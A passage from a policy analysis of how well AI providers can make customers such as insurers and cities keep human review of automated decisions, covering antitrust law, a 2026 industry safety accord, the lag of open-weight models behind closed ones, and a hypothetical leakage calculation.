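Google had made its pledge in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. It also promised not to build surveillance technology that violated international norms, and it dropped both promises in 2025. When it announced the change, its AI leaders cited global competition for leadership in AI. By early 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift their guardrails for government users on unclassified systems, according to Urwin.

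The difference probably depends largely on who wanted the rules changed. The Pentagon is one large buyer that could demand looser terms and use competition among suppliers to get them. No single insurer or city has that much influence.

A less flattering explanation is that the review rules cost providers little. Customers can usually skip the review without the provider noticing, so they have no need to look for a more lenient seller, and the provider loses no sales by keeping a rule it doesn't enforce. If so, we can infer little from the rules' stability about how they would survive competition. A better test would be whether they lasted after one provider started to audit insurers and close accounts while its rivals did not.

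### The antitrust obstacle

Providers could resolve the dilemma by agreeing to keep the rule, but the agreement might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors agree not to sell to certain customers or for certain uses, a court may treat the agreement as an illegal group boycott.

Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. A society of professional engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. In 1986 it ruled against a group of Indiana dentists who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers. The dentists argued that insurers who relied on X-rays alone might refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed. AI providers would be making a similar argument if they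 jointly refused to serve insurers that lack qualified reviewers.

The providers would have a somewhat better case than the dentists, because an insurer could still buy the model if it hired reviewers. A court would probably weigh the shared rule's benefits against its harm to competition (the "rule of reason") instead of condemning it outright, but the dentists lost under that approach too.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Huamani quotes his suggestion that the US government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the idea of a federal framework but replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then disclosed that the company had been working with Anthropic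 and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

Four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which makes a paid subscription worth less. They seek triple damages and an injunction on behalf of paying subscribers nationwide. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, with no leaked documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance.

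The complaint also cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky. If courts accept this, a provider that openly asks whether a joint rule is legal will be giving evidence to anyone who later wants to sue it. The case is about the pace of development, so it won't directly settle whether providers may agree on conditions of use. The plaintiffs don't object to each company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for an exemption.

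Congress and the administration seem unlikely to grant an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption from Congress and regulators, which is more than Amodei had asked for in public. Critics of large technology companies are also unsympathetic, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

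Antitrust specialists mostly oppose an exemption too, but many think existing law leaves room for cooperation. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption and welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a plan. One said industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another, citing the engineers' case, doubted that regulators are allowed to trade competition for safety at all. The Chamber published anonymous comments and no vote count, so the poll is better evidence of the range of opinion than of how many experts hold each view.

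The Justice Department and the FTC are updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The new guidelines could include an example about shared conditions of use, which would help providers more than general assurances about safety.

### Lawful routes to a common rule

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over antitrust waivers suggests. The main ways providers could have the same rules on human oversight are an industry standard, separate policies that happen to match, and commitments to a government.

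An industry standard would be the most useful of these for review. A standards body could define a "meaningful" review, including the reviewer's training, the minimum records and how often to test reviewers with planted errors. Each provider would then decide for itself whether to require the standard, just as the card industry's council leaves enforcement to others. One of the Chamber's experts thought a standards organisation might work under current law. Large members could write a standard that only large companies can afford, so the process would need to include smaller providers, customers and people affected by the decisions.

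Separate policies are legally safer, provided that each company decides alone. On the day Amodei published his essay, OpenAI said it would match an Anthropic commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). The September lawsuit suggests that quietly copying a rival's policy is safer than announcing it as a reply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft already have broadly similar requirements for human involvement. But nothing obliges any of them to keep those requirements, so the incentives in the payoff table still apply.

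A commitment to a government adds some public pressure. On 29 September, 11 days after the lawsuit, all four defendants joined Meta and Nvidia in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use
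- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes problems

The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord's suggestion that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals on 3 December. The companies are to hire auditors by 31 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives January dates for control standards and board reviews.

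None of the four layers requires a customer to have a person review decisions. People at the provider are supposed to oversee its models, but that wouldn't help a patient whose insurer uses them to reject claims in batches. Of the three routes, only the separate usage policies currently include a human oversight rule for customers.

| Route | Antitrust risk | Cost of leaving | Human oversight rule for customers |
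|---|---|---|---|
| Industry standard | Fairly low if the process is open and adoption is voluntary | Loss of certification, if buyers care about it | No common rulebook yet |
| Separate policies | Low if each company decides alone | Mostly bad publicity | Yes, with differing requirements |
| White House accord | Unclear, because the government encourages cooperation but does not compel it | Political embarrassment | None among its four layers |

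The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and they could discuss human review at those meetings. A promise to the president would make it more embarrassing for a provider to drop the rule for a large insurer. It would help much less with the Pentagon, because the government would be both the recipient of the promise and the customer asking for an exception.

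## How much use escapes through open-weight models

A rival provider can choose to keep the same rules, but nobody can make that choice for an open-weight model once its parameters are public. In 2026 the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four to ten months, depending on who measured the gap. An insurer that loses its Claude account for skipping human reviews can therefore continue skipping them with an open model about as good as the best closed model of half a year earlier.

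### Why nobody can recall a published model

A customer who uses an open-weight model downloads it and runs it on their own computers, so the developer has no access key to revoke. If the developer deletes the model from its website, the customer's copy still works, and so do the copies that other people have posted elsewhere. As UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

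Copies are also hard to trace. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models together with the House's select committee on China, warns that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. That makes a model harder to find than the Chinese telecoms equipment in American networks, which inspectors could locate and Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove.

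In August, the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, held back the parameters of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai then published them under the MIT licence, which puts almost no conditions on use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of such work. Z.ai could also have required registration, but only before it published the parameters.

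### What a licence can still do

Meta publishes the parameters of its Llama models but has tried to control their use through the licence. The policy attached to Llama 2 contained 44 of the 127 restrictions that Klyman catalogued in 2024, including one on weapons. More than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, used the same licence.

If an army laboratory downloads Llama and adapts it to suggest targets, it breaks the licence, but Meta may never find out, because the laboratory's requests don't pass through Meta's computers. If a journalist tells Meta, the company can protest or sue, but the laboratory can keep using the model in the meantime.

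A lawsuit might fail even against an ordinary company. These licences rely on copyright, and Klyman notes that it is unclear whether copyright protects trained models. A developer may also be unable to sue somebody who got the model from another user. The Llama licence requires users to cover Meta's losses if a third party sues over what they do with the model, but that clause doesn't help people the model has harmed.

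Klyman expects most private-sector users to comply with licences because they dislike legal risk, so a licence that required human review of loan refusals might well change what a bank does. But open developers seem to have put their restrictions in the wrong place, because they were stricter than closed developers where users were least likely to obey. Neumann and Jones (2024), in *PRISM*, used Klyman's data to compare the two groups. Open developers had fewer restrictions on sensitive economic and justice uses (1.46 on average, against 2.00), but more on high-risk uses such as national security threats (2.23 against 1.11). Klyman suggests one reason is that a developer loses little by banning a use if it can't enforce the ban.

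Many leading open models now have no restrictions on use. The research group Epoch AI classes Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, Z.ai's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as "unrestricted" in its May 2026 data, though it lists Google's Gemma 4 as restricted. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, but it presents this as a way to earn money.

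Neumann and Jones propose a technical substitute for the shutoff that open-weight models lack. A developer would supply separate filters that check requests and answers, and the model would stop running if the user didn't keep them up to date. This might suit a hospital that wants the protection, but it would do much less to restrain a user who doesn't, since that user controls the whole computer.

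### How far open models trail

Evaluators usually measure the gap between open and closed models by taking an open model, finding the first closed model that did equally well, and counting the months between their releases. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, runs its own tests, some of which are not public. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* cover only hacking skills. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks.

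| Source | Open model | Abilities tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January 2026 | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
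| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | The best available | General, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | The best available | General, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

Most of these results are compatible with a gap of about half a year. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on the kinds of question in a public benchmark, which makes the model look better than it is. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about two months behind the leading American models, whereas CAISI's put it eight months behind. A smaller bias makes open models look worse than they are, because evaluators often use outside hosting companies to run them on private tests, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

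The apparent gap between Chinese and American models also depends on the kind of test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) argued in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 might have closed most of it, partly because the model ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a text leaderboard. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported that Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5.

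The sources also disagree about the trend. UK AISI found that the gap on hacking, which was six to ten months in 2025, had since narrowed. In the LessWrong analysis, the general gap has grown since January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. None of the sources tested anything like ranking applications for housing benefit, so all these figures are only a rough guide to the decisions that the oversight rules cover.

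### How long a rule covers a new ability

If open models are six months behind, a provider's rule applies to nearly everyone who wants to use a new ability in its first six months or so. After that, it applies only to those who choose to keep using the provider's model instead of an open one.

A delay of six months before open-weight models catch up can be useful. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete attacks on software by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before similarly capable models arrived. It also reports, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of this kind. Anthropic competes with Z.ai,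 the developer of GLM-5.3, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking.

A five-month head start does lasting good because defenders only have to fix a flaw once. Human oversight is different, because a city will need caseworkers to review rankings for as long as people apply for housing benefit.

A provider's rule still binds customers who always want the best model, which may well include a laboratory that designs drugs. But many customers only need a model that is good enough, and a reader's comment on the LessWrong analysis suggests that open models keep these customers once the models pass a certain level of ability. The housing-benefit tool only reads a file and applies published criteria. Open models have probably been able to do that passably for some time, so the six-month gap offers hardly any protection here.

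Customers may stay with closed models longer than the scores imply. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) finds closed models more robust than open ones with similar scores, and predicts that this will matter most where a person keeps bringing the model new problems. An analyst's assistant fits that description better than software that makes the same kind of recommendation 10,000 times.

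### Whether the gap will widen

The US chip rule of November 2026 could slow the Chinese developers that release most of the leading open models. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in data centres abroad.

Slower releases would matter more than the average gap suggests. Suppose an open model is four months behind the closed models when it appears, and the closed models keep improving steadily. The gap will grow to ten months if its successor arrives six months later, and to 16 months if the successor takes a year. Other developers would probably release something in between, so the real effect should be smaller.

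Money and politics could have the same effect. Interconnects expects Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding trouble, possibly by the end of 2026, and the effects to show in their models three to nine months later. According to *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026), policy analysts think Beijing may soon change its rules because the models are becoming so capable. The House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Better defences against distillation might also slow developers that depend on American models' answers.

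A wider gap would keep new abilities under providers' rules for longer, but it wouldn't affect models that people have already downloaded. Similarly, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that export controls mainly restrict the chips needed to train frontier models, while open models reduce the computing power a factory needs to use AI. If Beijing did stop new open releases, some foreign customers might switch to Chinese companies' APIs, which would bring them back under a provider's rules, though not Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

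### How much of the use is already outside

Nobody has a good figure for the share of AI use that runs on open models. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that Chinese open models are already widely used in the American economy, and that much of this use is hard to track. It gathered some of its examples by writing to companies. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that Airbnb used an Alibaba model for customer service, and that the maker of the coding tool Cursor reportedly built its model on one from Moonshot.

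AI Productivity's *80% of US AI Startups Now Use Chinese Open-Source Models, Congress Warned* attributes the 80 per cent estimate to *Two Loops*. This is the most striking figure but also one of the weakest, because a startup that uses a small Chinese model to sort its email and Claude for everything else could count towards it. Startups are also not the insurers, employers and city governments that the oversight rules are mainly about. The same article reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, which is evidence that developers like to adapt them but doesn't measure how many people rely on the results.

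Much of the appeal of open-weight models is their price. UK AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Most companies that move to an open model are presumably trying to save money, not to avoid a rule about human review, but the move frees them from that rule anyway.

Some users switch to open-weight models because they lose access to closed ones. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to citizens. A foreign company that lost access that week had an obvious replacement. Every restriction on closed models, even a well-meant one, gives customers another reason to try an open model.

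### Hosted, private and embedded use

Some use of open models is still under a company's control. Many customers rent access to an open model from a cloud company, which runs it on its own computers and can close their accounts, just as Anthropic can with its own customers. The cloud company's policy may also set conditions on uses that the developer's licence permits. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google all required human review of decisions about individuals on every model they host, the requirement would cover a good deal of open-model use.

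Klyman saw little evidence in 2024 that cloud hosts had built the tools to enforce each developer's policy, though one host might carry models from half a dozen developers with quite different policies. A customer can also take the same model to another host. Evaluators use some hosts for secret tests because those hosts promise to keep no record of requests, which would also leave an investigator with nothing to examine.

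eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that organisations running a model on their own computers must provide their own access controls, logs, monitoring and policy enforcement. A careful bank may do this better than an AI company would, but if a bank is careless, it has no outside supplier to notice its lapses. Governments haven't filled this gap so far. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says the White House's voluntary reviews cover the hacking risks of certain closed models but reportedly leave out open ones.

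The third possibility is a small model inside a machine, such as a drone, a camera or a car. The model may never connect to a provider or a cloud company, and the machine may not even have a network connection.

Embedded models matter most for the autonomous weapons that diplomats discussed in Geneva. The largest open models don't fit in such a weapon. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which would take up 320 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, far more than a small drone can carry. But the weapon only needs to recognise a vehicle in a picture, and an army can train a small model for that without a frontier provider's help. More general models are also getting small enough to carry. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models that can run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

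The second private use is military analysis and planning before an attack. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, says that leading Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning. Energy use and slow responses have kept armies from deploying them widely. Armies can usually overcome such cost and engineering obstacles if they want to, and a ban by Anthropic or OpenAI doesn't add to them.

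For decisions on credit and jobs, hosted use probably matters most. If the firm that sells the housing-benefit tool lost its Claude account, it would most likely rent an open model from a cloud company, because its business is selling software and it doesn't want to maintain expensive chips. Many small lenders and recruitment agencies would do the same. Large banks have the engineers and the confidential data to justify running a model themselves, but their regulators can inspect how they make decisions. Rules at the big cloud companies would therefore cover many of the customers that nobody else watches closely. The cloud companies would still have to find out whether a person had reviewed each decision, which they can't see any better than Anthropic can.

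### A leakage calculation

Rough numbers can show how these problems combine. Suppose customers everywhere would breach a human-review rule 1,000 times a year if no provider enforced it. Suppose also that providers with the rule handle 70 per cent of the relevant use, so 700 of the breaches take place on their models, and that they stop 420 of those, or 60 per cent. If half of the 420 move to an open model or another supplier and continue there, the rule prevents the other 210, or 21 per cent of the original 1,000.

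The general formula multiplies three numbers:

prevented share = share of use under the rule × share of breaches stopped there × (1 − leakage)

All the percentages in this table are hypothetical, including those in the example above:

| Case | Use under the rule | Breaches stopped | Leakage | Breaches prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 70% | 60% | 50% | 21% |
| Fewer customers use bound providers | 40% | 60% | 50% | 12% |
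| Providers rarely notice breaches | 70% | 10% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Few customers can switch | 70% | 60% | 10% | 38% |
| Nearly all can switch | 70% | 60% | 90% | 4% |
| New ability that open models lack | 95% | 60% | 10% | 51% |
| The same ability a year later | 50% | 60% | 80% | 6% |
| Big cloud hosts adopt the rule too | 85% | 60% | 30% | 36% |
| Weapon with its own model on board | 5% | 60% | 90% | 0.3% |

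For decisions about individuals, poor detection may be a bigger problem than open models. If providers notice only a tenth of skipped reviews, the rule prevents 3.5 per cent of breaches when half the use escapes to open models, and only 7 per cent when none does. For weapons, by contrast, the rule covers so little of the use that better detection would barely change the result.

The three numbers also affect one another. Suppose providers start to audit customers and stop 90 per cent of breaches instead of 60, but leakage rises from 50 to 70 per cent because more customers have a reason to leave. The rule then prevents 18.9 per cent of breaches, slightly less than before. Honest customers who find the audits tiresome may also leave, which would lower the share of use under the rule. Stricter enforcement works best on the newest abilities, where customers can't easily replace the model.

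None of the three numbers is known for human review. The share of use is uncertain even for AI in general, and nobody has published it for benefits, loans or hiring. Providers publish how many accounts they ban but not how many breaches they miss. The closest figure to a measured leakage rate comes from McCoy and colleagues' payment study, in which sellers moved to another bank after a complaint in 69 per cent of cases, though some would have changed banks anyway.

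Leakage would be the easiest of the three to measure, at least among customers who reply truthfully. The House committees requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's developer and learned about the models they use. A regulator could make similar requests to companies that have lost an account for skipping reviews, to find out which model they use now and whether anybody reviews its recommendations.
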